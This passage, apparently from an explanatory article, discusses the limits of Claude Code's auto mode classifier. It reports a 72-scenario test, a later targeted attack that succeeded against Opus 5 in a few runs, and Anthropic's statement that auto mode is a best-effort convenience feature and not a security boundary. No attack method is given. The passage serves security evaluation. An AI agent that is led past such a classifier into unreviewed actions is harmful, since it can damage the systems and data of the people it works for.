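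Willison responded to the zero by asking for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that August, a targeted attack from outside the 72 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in a small number of runs. This doesn't contradict the test result, which put no upper bound on the success rate of other kinds of attack.

Anthropic reportedly responded that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that real containment requires isolating the agent and restricting its network access. In its August announcement, Anthropic was more confident, stating that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. But it also acknowledged that a classifier-based system can't eliminate risk, and it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes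 to production systems.
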